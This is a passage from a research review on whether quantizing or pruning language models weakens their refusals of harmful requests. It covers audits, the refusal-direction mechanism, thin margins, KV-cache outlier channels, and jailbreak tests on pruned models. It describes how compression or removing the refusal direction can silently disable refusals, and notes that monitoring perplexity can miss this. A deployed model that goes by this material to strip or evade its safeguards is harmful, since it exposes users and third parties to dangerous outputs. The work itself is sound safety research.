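Kadadekar also proposed a cheaper way to pick out suspicious builds. A model with intact safety training tends to refuse in stock phrases, so many of its refusals open with the same few words. In the builds that lost refusals, those that remained had more varied openings and ran longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index measures this in four ways:

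- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the share of openings that occur only once or are otherwise distinct
- how evenly the refusals are spread over the different openings
- the average length of a refusal

For each build, the tester calculates how far each number has moved from the baseline and rescales the change so that the largest in the study equals 1. The index is a weighted sum of the four changes, with more weight on those that tracked lost refusals most closely. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share fell by 34 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build's index was 0.43, and Kadadekar treated an index of 0.10 or higher as a reason to test a build directly.

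At that threshold, the index flagged all ten hidden dangers and near misses, along with 12 other builds, and passed the other 23. But Kadadekar chose the measures, weights and threshold using these same 45 builds. As a partial check, Kadadekar recalculated the weights 45 times, each time leaving out the build to be scored, and got the same result. That check kept the same measures and threshold, so testing whether the index works elsewhere would require builds from another study.

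Using the index also saves little work. To calculate it, the tester has to give harmful prompts to both models and collect their refusals. Counting those refusals takes little extra effort and shows directly whether the compressed model still refuses.

### How much weight the large losses can bear

Kadadekar worked alone, and no person checked the labels. Two model judges agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, which makes errors by only one judge less likely but doesn't rule out errors they share. The losses in the table of individual builds were measured without the main judge, apparently by matching phrases, and the two methods can differ widely. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, their refusal rates differ by 65 points. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points in the table, but the judge found no change above 51 in any GPTQ build. The 3-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B counts as a hidden danger with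 a loss of 13.6 points, but the judge found no change above 8.2 in any build of that format. Some of the table's losses are therefore probably too high, though a loss of around 50 points would still be very serious.

Microsoft released phi-2 as a research model without training it on human feedback, the usual source of refusals. Any refusals it gave at full precision may have come from its training text, so they are little evidence of whether trained safety behaviour survives. Leaving phi-2 out reduces the seven cases to six.

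A more serious problem is that Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other programs. The audit has only one baseline for each model, and the total of 51 combinations suggests that it came from the GGUF runs. For two of the models, the baseline seems to have been an 8-bit build. Comparing AWQ and GPTQ builds with a GGUF baseline would change both the rounding and the program. Programs can differ in how they lay out a prompt, including the markers that show where the user's turn ends, and a chat model may refuse less when it receives a layout it wasn't trained on.

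A change of program would also help explain the oddest numbers in the audit. Rounding discards information, so it is hard to see why it would raise Llama-3.2-1B's quality score by more than 8 points. A different prompt layout could change the style of every answer, bringing the answers closer to the reference answers while weakening refusals. Running the uncompressed models through the same programs as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would test this conjecture.

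Other audits of the same model make the conjecture somewhat more plausible. Abbas and colleagues made a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B with NF4, a format that needs no calibration data and spaces its 16 levels to suit the usual spread of a model's weights. On 520 harmful prompts, the build's refusal rate was 0.4 points lower than the original's. Li and colleagues also used NF4, and their build refused more often than the original. Kadadekar's own Q4_K_M build changed by at most 2.7 points on the judge's measure. So 4-bit compression doesn't always cause a large drop in Llama-3.2-1B's refusals. Either AWQ and GPTQ damage refusals in a way that NF4 and Q4_K_M don't, or something else in the AWQ and GPTQ runs lowered the refusal rate.

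Results for AWQ and GPTQ in other models are much milder. Kharinaev and colleagues measured a loss of 1.7 points for an AWQ build of Mistral-7B, compared with Kadadekar's 15.9. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested both methods on English jailbreak prompts. Gemma-7B's share of safe answers rose by 0.7 points with AWQ and 0.5 with GPTQ. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ, but the original model's score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Most of Prasad and Pal's AWQ builds also showed little loss of safety.

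Published tests have found few AWQ or GPTQ builds that lose 20 or more points, and most of those cases come from one audit with a doubtful baseline. They are still worth considering, since SmolLM3-3B also did much worse after AWQ compression in Prasad and Pal's test. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* also found safety losses with mainstream methods and tries to repair them. AWQ and GPTQ both depend on calibration data and several settings, so the same model can have both good and bad builds.

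### Smaller losses in very small models

The best-checked evidence that 4-bit rounding reduces refusals comes from Abbas and colleagues' tests of eight very small models. Refusals fell significantly in four models and rose significantly in none. They fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B, 9.8 in SmolLM2-360M, 6.2 in Gemma-3-1B and 4.0 in SmolLM2-135M. In the other four, including both Qwen models, refusals changed by no more than 1.2 points.

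In SmolLM2-1.7B, 28% of the prompts flipped. A second judge, WildGuard, agreed with the keyword count on the direction of the change in all eight models, and quadrupling the answer length limit for SmolLM2-1.7B left its loss almost unchanged at 18.8 points. So this loss doesn't depend on a single detector or on answers that were cut off. Across all eight models, about 28% of the prompts already received a harmful answer before compression, and compression raised that share by only 2.6 points on average.

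Rounding can make a model refuse harmful requests more often as well as less often. Kaya found one 4-bit build that complied with harmful requests more often than its original and another that complied less often, while Q4_K_M builds of the same two models showed no change.

### Rounding the model's working memory

Many programs can round the key-value cache as well as the weights to save memory. A model writes one token at a time and uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next. For each token, every layer computes a key, which it uses to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes to them. The program stores these keys and values in the cache so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B needs 128 KB per token at 16 bits, so 8,000 tokens take up about 1 GB,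 which is a lot on a phone.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests how rounding the KV cache affects refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, keeping the weights at 16 bits and rounding only the cache. They used 1,894 prompts from five sets and judged the answers with WildGuard. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. It doesn't count changes from compliance to refusal, so it can't show the net change.

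In the clearest case, Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache complied with 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so an operator monitoring perplexity would not have noticed the problem.

The same treatment had very different effects on other models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals (about four prompts) with a 4-bit cache and 1.7% with a 3-bit cache. Gemma-2-9B lost almost none at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits and had already begun to fail at 6 bits.

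The silent loss of refusals in Mistral-7B is more worrying than the near-total loss in Qwen2.5-7B, because anyone who used the compressed Qwen model would notice that it was broken. With a 6-bit cache, its perplexity was 1,803 times the original's, and its score on a test of following instructions dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%. A judge that has to choose between refusal and compliance may also count garbled text as compliance, although such text doesn't help an attacker. Abbas and colleagues cite a separate test of a smaller Qwen model in which compressing the cache reduced the number of refusals found by a keyword detector but not the number found by a classifier.

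An 8-bit cache can also make a model refuse less often, depending on the format. In vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with another that represents numbers more finely. In a simulation with 256 evenly spaced levels, it lost 0.2%.

Testing the model file isn't enough to show how reliably the model will refuse on a device. The program that runs the model sets the precision of the cache, so the same model can refuse reliably in one app and less reliably in another. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* leaves open what happens when both the weights and the cache are rounded, as they may well be on a phone with little memory.

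### Bit width, method and size

Rounding the weights to 8 bits has little effect on how often a model refuses. In Li and colleagues' test of six models, 43 answers flipped at 8 bits, slightly more of them towards refusal than compliance, while 80 flipped at 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues found one significant change at 8 bits, also towards refusal. GGUF builds at 5 and 6 bits performed equally well, though the evidence for this comes from Kadadekar's six models.

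At four bits, results start to depend on the particular build. Below that, losses become more common but still vary. Kadadekar's 2-bit GGUF builds changed by up to 16 points on the judge's measure, while the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama-3.1-8B lost only 4 points in Kharinaev and colleagues' test. AQLM was designed for very low precision, and a good method can evidently offset some of the harm from using fewer bits.

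Q4_K_M has the best record of the 4-bit methods so far. Kadadekar and Kaya tested eight Q4_K_M builds between them and detected no shift in judged refusals in any build. However, eight is a small sample, and other publishers may use different settings or calibration data. NF4, AWQ and GPTQ have each had both harmless and harmful results, so knowing that a build uses one of these methods is little help in predicting whether it still refuses.

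Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better, at least within a family. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ caused losses about three times as large in the 1-billion-weight Llama as in the 3-billion-weight one, and Li and colleagues also found fewer flips in larger Llama models. When Xu and colleagues rounded the cache to 4 bits, Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, stayed safe, but Mistral-7B did not. Family can matter more than size, though. In the same test, Mistral-7B had far more flips than the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. The largest version of SmolLM2 lost more refusals than the two smaller ones, but those refused few harmful requests to begin with, so they had fewer refusals to lose.

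The four audits, by Kadadekar, Abbas, Li and Kaya, include no model with more than 8 billion weights, though people now run models three times that size on laptops. The newest model in them is a Qwen3 model from July 2025, so they contain no results for Gemma 4 or Apple's 2026 on-device models. Google and Apple also use quantization-aware training for their phone builds, whereas the builds in the audits were made by rounding a finished model. Quantization-aware training might preserve refusals better or change them in some other way, depending on whether the training data includes requests that the model should refuse.

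## Why does rounding weaken refusal in one model and not in another?

Differences in how researchers measure refusal explain only some of the disagreement between audits. Kaya tested three small models with the same tool, prompts and judge, but 4-bit rounding still made one more compliant in one test, made another less compliant in a different test, and had no clear effect on the third. Researchers have proposed several explanations, based on how close the original model was to giving the opposite answer, where refusal is represented in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing and generating text), and the exact pattern of the rounding errors. All of them draw on two older findings about uncompressed models.

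### How a model comes to refuse

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues studied the plain and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that opens with an apology nearly always goes on to refuse, but the model is much more likely to answer if the reply starts by complying. Rounding can therefore undo a refusal by changing a single token near the start.

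Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the usual training methods and that developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe tokens at each position. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training, and the models also resisted better when a reply had already begun to comply. A model can also carry a clear internal signal of harm while it is writing harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through a reply, and read the activations there. Those activations separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly the further the reply had gone.

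The other finding is about the activations themselves. At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average these points over prompts that the model refuses, do the same for prompts that it answers, and subtract:

*r* = (average over refused prompts) − (average over answered prompts).

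The refusal direction, *r*, is the direction in a model's activations along which refused prompts differ from answered ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a separate *r* for each layer. Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The chat models they tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When they removed the activations' component along *r*, the models largely lost the ability to refuse, and when they added *r*, the models refused harmless instructions.

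Later work complicates the single-direction account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two papers from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests that were too vague. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Removing one direction also left other components of refusal in place. A single direction is still a convenient summary, but a compressed model could lose refusals through a change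 that this direction doesn't capture.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

In November 2026, Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to see whether 4-bit rounding changes refusal more than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, gave every build the same prompts as its original, and used 8-bit builds to show how much labels change when a model has barely changed. The main 4-bit format divides weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest level, using 4.5 bits per weight.

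In the first setting, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the start of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. In the second, it received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its own replies. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, from the original to the 4-bit build, as scored by the model judge.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
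| Reply already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompt, model begins | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 shifts are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Using human labels, the first shift is +19.4, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The second comes from 67 prompts whose label changed. The original complied and the build didn't in 54 of them, and the build complied and the original didn't in the other 13. No 8-bit build shifted significantly.

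These results don't show that the 4-bit Llama is safer. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose, from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its refusal rate on ordinary safe requests stayed the same. Kaya hadn't registered the jailbreak-style comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the build seems to have become more sensitive to the jailbreak style without getting better at recognising harm.

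The first-tokens finding fits Llama's result well. When Kaya started the replies to the same jailbreak prompts with a short, generic compliant opening, the 10-point drop shrank to 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Rounding had changed how Llama began its replies but had little effect on what followed. Qwen2.5-3B's result is harder to explain. Its shift appeared with as few as two tokens of a compliant opening, but not on the jailbreak prompts with the generic opening, so the type of request may also matter.

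General damage to the models doesn't explain the pattern either. Kaya measured damage as the drop in the probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. MXFP4 did the most damage to every model by this measure, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's continuation of harmful replies almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Llama had the largest shift of the three models at 4 bits, even though it was damaged the least.

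### Real errors and artificial ones

The remaining possibility was that any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding disrupts refusal, with each model tending to shift in its own direction. To test this, Kaya changed the weights by the same amount in patterns other than rounding.

Call the original weights *W* and the rounding errors *E*, so that the 4-bit build is *W* + *E*. In the worked example from the first section, rounding turned a weight of 0.23 into 0.20, which makes its *E* equal to −0.03. Kaya made the artificial versions as follows and stored them all at 16 bits:

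| Version | How Kaya made it | 0.23 becomes | Qwen2.5-3B, reply begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | Ordinary rounding | 0.20 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | *W* − *E* | 0.26 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (3 versions) | Errors swapped among the weights in a group | 0.23 plus another weight's error | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (3 versions) | Random noise of equal overall size | 0.23 plus noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
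| Half size | *W* + ½*E* | 0.215 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | *W* + 2*E* | 0.17 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

As a check, Kaya also stored *W* + *E* at 16 bits. That copy reproduced both shifts (+4.8 and −10.7), so they came from the errors in the weights rather than from the low-bit arithmetic.

The most informative control is the mirror, which has errors of the same size in the same places as the real build, but with the signs reversed. If any disturbance of that size made Llama refuse more, the mirror would have too, but Llama's compliance rose instead. Neither model's mirror shift is significant on its own, though each differs clearly from the shift in the real build. The shuffled and Gaussian versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero.

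A simple approximation accounts for most of this. If the errors are small, the change in compliance is roughly a weighted sum of them:

shift ≈ *a* × (*g*₁*E*₁ + *g*₂*E*₂ + …),

where *a* is the scale (1 for the real build, −1 for the mirror) and each *g* is the amount by which compliance rises when that weight increases slightly. Changing the sign of every error changes the sign of the sum, and doubling the errors doubles it. Shuffling them breaks the match between errors and weights, so the sum will be positive about as often as negative. Kaya found that behaviour did change almost in a straight line with *a*, by about 4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama. So the size of the error affects how far a model moves, while its pattern decides which way. Llama's half-size version is a warning for anyone who relies on perplexity: its text predictions had barely changed, by an amount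 probably too small for such a check to notice, and it already complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks.

Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific", which could be read as a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Llama's six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the real build's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. Six versions are too few to establish that rounding errors as a class do more harm than random errors of equal size, and the results don't require that to be true. They show that each set of errors has its own effect, which can't be predicted from their size. Llama may also tend to shift slightly downward whatever the errors, because the shuffled versions alone averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift.

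This helps explain why audits of the same model disagree. AWQ, GPTQ, MXFP4 and Q4_K_M leave different errors in the same weights, so they are in effect different draws. In Kaya's tests, AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0). GPTQ moved Llama by −5.2, and MXFP4 moved it by −16.0 even though MXFP4's errors had almost nothing in common with those of the default format. Q4_K_M shifted neither model. Its 5.0 bits per weight don't explain this, since another format with the same number of bits made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more compliant.

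### Thin margins

Kaya's experiment is about the overall rate. A separate line of work asks which individual decisions change, and answers that they are mostly the ones the original nearly made differently. The margin, *m*, is the gap between the score of the model's preferred answer and that of the best alternative. Rounding disturbs both scores, and the decision flips if the disturbance is larger than the gap and in the wrong direction. If the disturbances follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, then

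probability of a flip = Φ(−|*m*| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with no margin flips half the time, one with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 3σ flips about once in 700 times.

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this on reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores for training or selection. In each of 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The share of all decisions with margins that small fell from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% in one with 8 billion from the same family, which helps explain why small models flip more. The formula is only approximate. It predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, but for chat models acting as judges it sometimes predicted far too few, at worst 23.6% when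 the true figure was 37.6%.

Other work on decision-making models offers similar evidence. In one of the two models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, the original was less than 70% confident on about a sixth of the questions, and those questions accounted for 90% of the flips in the Q4_K_M build. But another 4-bit build of that model also flipped its answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original had been at least 90% confident.

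The most relevant study of refusals is by Razan and Shivam (2026). According to Kaya, they compared how random noise and real 4-bit errors affect the margin of the first token. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model broke, as the margin explanation predicts, but random noise predicted fewer flips than the real errors caused. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for ordinary next-word choices, where random noise caused 14% more flips than real compression that changed the model's predictions by the same amount. Treating rounding as noise evidently gives only a rough estimate of how many decisions will flip, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

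Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (August 2026) propose a different rule. After studying sixteen models, they concluded that quantization mostly shrinks margins and does not simply add noise to them. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small decision models, gives their rule as

margin after ≈ *c* × margin before + *b*, with *c* usually below 1.

Flips must come from the offset *b* or from scatter around the line, because shrinkage only multiplies a margin by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. With *c* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.3, for example, a margin of 0.3 flips to −0.06, while a margin of 3 only falls to 2.1. The rule took a different form in the small model that *Sirius-Tiamat* examined, where compression lowered margins and made them noisier without shrinking them towards zero. The starting margin still predicted well which items would flip.

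Wide margins help explain why refusal of openly harmful requests often changes little after 4-bit rounding. *QuantiBias* (2026) argues that these margins are wide because safety training directly reinforces those refusals. Jailbreaks and harmless requests that look dangerous have narrower margins.

Margins alone don't explain the direction of the overall change. Noise that is equally likely to push either way produces a net shift only if more of the close calls lie on one side. A model that refuses nearly everything has more weak refusals than weak compliances, so noise should make it refuse a little less. Llama's result doesn't fit that pattern. The original complied with 45% of the jailbreaks, not far from an even split, yet four fifths of the flips went towards refusal. Its close calls could conceivably have been mostly among the prompts it answered, but then the random versions should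 also have moved it consistently towards refusal, and on average they barely did. The real errors pushed many prompts the same way, much as a nonzero *b* would if every margin were measured as refusal minus compliance.

### How the refusal direction can stay put while refusals fall

Even if one direction controls refusal, the measurements don't support the idea that rounding weakens refusal by damaging that direction. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar found a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the direction in the original model and the direction in every quantized build examined, whether or not the build had lost refusals. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, so values above 0.97 correspond to angles of at most about 14 degrees. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), cited by Kaya, found values above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ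 builds.

These findings are compatible with a large loss of refusals because researchers calculate the direction as the difference between two averages. If rounding moves the activations for every prompt by the same amount, both averages move together, their difference doesn't change, and the cosine is exactly 1. The shift can still change which prompts the model refuses. If a model refuses whenever a prompt lies at 5 or more along the direction, and rounding moves everything down by 0.6, a request that was at 5.3 is now at 4.7 and gets an answer. The cosine also doesn't measure length. Refused and answered prompts could move much closer together, which would shorten *r* without changing its direction and leave less room between them for a reliable decision.

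A better test is therefore where each prompt lies along the direction, which Kaya measured at the point where the model starts or continues its reply. The measurements matched the models' behaviour only in some cases. The real errors moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations away from refusal (−0.80) and Llama's slightly towards it (+0.13), in line with their behaviour, and the mirrored errors moved each model's activations the other way. But MXFP4 moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations almost as far from refusal (−0.61) without making the model more compliant, and the default build moved them further still on the jailbreak prompts (−1.42), where the model's behaviour didn't shift. In Llama, the doubled errors caused the largest fall in compliance even though they moved the activations away from refusal.

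So position along the direction is related to refusal but doesn't determine it, at least in these builds. That is less surprising given the later work on refusal, which found more than one direction and a separate representation of harm. Rounding also disturbs the later layers, which turn the activations into words. Kaya's analysis is correlational, so it can't show which of these matters.

### Refusal and outlier channels

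Models differed even more sharply in Xu and colleagues' tests with a rounded key-value cache than in the tests with rounded weights. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, presented at ICML in 2026, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou trace these differences to where each model encodes refusal.

Each key or value in the cache is a list of numbers, and a channel is one position in that list. A few outlier channels take much larger values than the rest. If all the channels in a layer share one scale, these outliers widen the gap between rounding levels for every channel, just as a single outlier does in a group of weights. At 4 bits, an outlier channel with a range of 30 makes the gap 2, which leaves only two or three levels for a channel whose values span 3. If refusal depends on that narrow channel, rounding removes most of the information in it. With its own scale, the narrow channel would have a gap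 of 0.2.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* sets out a test based on this idea, called Per-Channel Reduction (PCR). The tester finds the layer where rounding does most harm to refusals, rounds it once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel, and counts the lost refusals each time:

PCR = 1 − (share lost with separate scales) / (share lost with a shared scale).

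If a shared scale loses 20% of refusals and separate scales lose 4%, PCR is 0.8. The expected PCR can be estimated from the channels' ranges. The average squared rounding error grows with the square of the gap, and so with the square of the range, which means separate scales remove about 1 − (refusal channel's range / widest range)² of the error in a refusal channel. If the widest range is 30, that is 99% for a refusal channel with a range of 3 but only 19% for one with a range of 27, because the shared scale already nearly fits a channel that is almost an outlier itself.

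Xu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. Refusal may depend on channels with a narrow range of values, which lose detail when they share a scale with outlier channels. Giving channels separate scales then helps a great deal. Refusal may instead depend on the outlier channels themselves, and separate scales then hardly help. Or it may be spread over so many layers that small losses add up and fixing one layer isn't enough. Rounding only the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B's cache to 3 bits removed 68.8% of its refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding the worst single layer removed 23.5%, but 33 of the 48 layers each removed more than 10% when rounded alone. The nine main models all scored above 30% on PCR, so in none of them did refusal depend purely on the outlier channels.

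The same reasoning may explain why refusals can disappear while perplexity hardly changes. Perplexity reflects all the dimensions of the activations, while refusal depends on only a few. If the signal in those few is weak, rounding noise overwhelms it long before it affects ordinary text. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* estimates that the refusal dimensions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the activations as a whole, though this figure assumes that their signal is far weaker than average. Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that the dispute over whether refusal has one direction or many reflects a spectrum from concentrated to spread-out refusal, and that post-training, not architecture, determines where a model falls on it. Their evidence comes from eleven models, a small sample for such a broad claim.

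It is uncertain how much of this applies to rounded weights, since all of these experiments left the weights at 16 bits. Common weight formats already give every 32 or 64 weights their own scale, so an outlier can reduce precision only for the other weights in its group. When Kaya reduced the group size from 64 to 32, Qwen2.5-3B's shift fell from 6.2 to 4.1 points. Coarse scales may have contributed to the shift, but most of it remained with the smaller groups.

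### Damage to the chat format

A more basic failure is possible at 2 bits, where the model may lose track of the markers that separate the user's turn from its own, and with them the layout in which it learned to refuse. According to Kaya's summary of *Quantization Breaks the Format* (EMNLP 2026), Park, Kim and Lee started the assistant's turn with compliant text in GGUF builds and found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

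Refusal failures at 2 bits may differ in kind from those at 4 bits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model quantized to 4 bits still performs the same computations, only less precisely, whereas at 2 bits essential components stop working. The paper studies how models recall facts, so applying this distinction to refusal is an inference. If it does apply, a 2-bit build can lose even refusals that had wide margins, because it no longer follows the conversation properly.

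Format damage can also occur at 4 bits without affecting refusal. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to stop at the end of its reply and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts. No other build in that test did this. Yet this was the build that continued harmful replies no more often than the original.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are largely compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Rounding errors change the model's scores for refusing and complying on each prompt, and the size of the change depends partly on where refusal is represented in the model. The model switches from refusing to complying if the errors shift the scores toward complying by more than the original gap between them. The explanations differ in what a tester has to measure and what can be predicted from the measurement.

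| Explanation | What a tester measures | What it can forecast | What it can't forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rounding error | The build and the original on the same prompts | The effect of making that build's errors somewhat larger or smaller | The effect of another method on the same model |
| Thin margins | The original's scores for each answer | Which prompts are likely to flip, and that small models will flip more | Whether refusals will rise or fall overall |
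| Outlier channels | Lost refusals with shared and separate scales | Whether finer scales will protect refusals when the cache is rounded | The effect of rounding the weights |
| Chat format | Whether the build keeps to its own turn | Trouble in very small models at 2 bits | Most shifts at 4 bits |

Only margins can be useful before a model is compressed, and they identify prompts worth testing but don't predict the results. The approximation behind Kaya's straight lines could in principle predict whether compliance will rise or fall. A developer who knew how compliance responds to each weight could multiply each proposed rounding error by that response and add the products to estimate the change. Kaya didn't attempt this, and nothing measured in that study, including bits per weight, perplexity and position along the refusal direction, reliably predicted which builds would shift.

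## Does refusal survive when parts of the model are removed?

The effect on refusal depends on how much a tool removes and whether it removes single weights or whole layers. Models that lost a small share of their individual weights mostly refused jailbreaks about as often as before, or slightly more often. When researchers removed whole layers from four small models, all four refused far fewer unsafe requests. Retraining restores many of those refusals, but the number depends on the training data.

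### How a tool chooses what to remove

The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores what each weight multiplies, although a small weight on a strong signal can matter more than a large weight on a weak one. Wanda, a popular pruning method, takes both into account:

score = |*w*| × ‖*x*‖,

where *w* is the weight and ‖*x*‖ is the strength of the input it multiplies (the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over some sample text). Among the weights that feed the same output, Wanda sets those with the lowest scores to zero. Here is an invented example with four weights, two of which have to go:

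| Weight | Strength of its input | Wanda score | Rule based on size alone | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | keeps it | removes it |
| −0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | removes it | keeps it |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | keeps it | keeps it |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | removes it | removes it |

SparseGPT, another common method, also adjusts the remaining weights to cancel part of the error, much as GPTQ does when rounding. Both methods normally use general web text as their sample, and the choice of sample can affect how well the pruned model performs. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods presented at the EMNLP conference, used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The model solved 36.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when pruned with the usual sample and 55.0% when pruned with a sample of reasoning problems.

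The 2:4 pattern can use the same scores, but it removes two weights from every group of four, even if all four have high scores. This rigidity hurts the model's performance. With the usual sample, the 2:4 version of the same model solved 9.3% of the problems, while the original solved 76.8%.

A tool that removes whole layers first scores each block, which contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. A common score, Block Influence, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a block's input and its output. A block that barely changes the direction of the activations scores close to 0, and the tool removes the lowest-scoring blocks. The score doesn't measure what a block's change does, so a block that makes a small adjustment essential to refusal could score low.

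### Which kinds of pruning speed up a device

Von Rad and colleagues measured the size and speed of several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a server chip:

| Version | File size | Tokens per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 GB | 41,500 | 955 ms |
| Half the weights removed, any pattern (Wanda) | 15.0 GB | 42,300 | 938 ms |
| Half the weights removed, 2:4 pattern (Wanda) | 15.0 GB | 71,200 | 588 ms |
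| Half the layers removed, then retrained | 8.5 GB | 78,600 | 548 ms |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 5.4 GB | 38,200 | 661 ms |

Setting scattered weights to zero saved no space and almost no time, because the file stores a zero in as many bits as any other weight. The 2:4 pattern helps only if both the chip and the program support it. In *LLMCBench*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) tested three programs for running models, and the pattern sped up only one. vLLM, one of the other two, has since added support for it, and von Rad and colleagues used vLLM for their measurements.

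Neither study tested phones or laptops. On those devices, removing layers is the most dependable way to speed up a model by pruning, since the result is an ordinary model with fewer layers. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* that this method needs no special software and that removing a block also removes its weights, cache and computation, though they didn't measure speed. The best-known evidence that pruning makes models safer comes from scattered pruning, which has very little benefit on a phone.

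### Light pruning and jailbreaks

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, wrote 225 harmful requests and put each into ten jailbreak templates, such as one that asks the model to play a character who ignores all rules. They gave these 2,250 prompts to three models with 7 billion weights each, before and after removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers with the pruning method Wanda. They didn't retrain the pruned models.

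Llama 2 Chat refused most often before pruning and also improved most. Its refusal rate peaked at 20% sparsity, with an average increase of 8.5% across five categories of harm, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused very little before pruning, hardly changed. *Pruning for Protection* describes 10 to 30% as the helpful range, but in its results for Llama 2 the benefit ended somewhere between 20% and 30%.

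These percentages also overstate how much of the model was removed. The attention layers hold about a third of Llama 2's weights, so pruning 20% of those weights removes only about 6% of the whole model. Pruning the feed-forward layers, or all layers, improved resistance less. That would make sense if the feed-forward layers produce much of the refusal behaviour, as they did in Zong and colleagues' experiments with copied layers.

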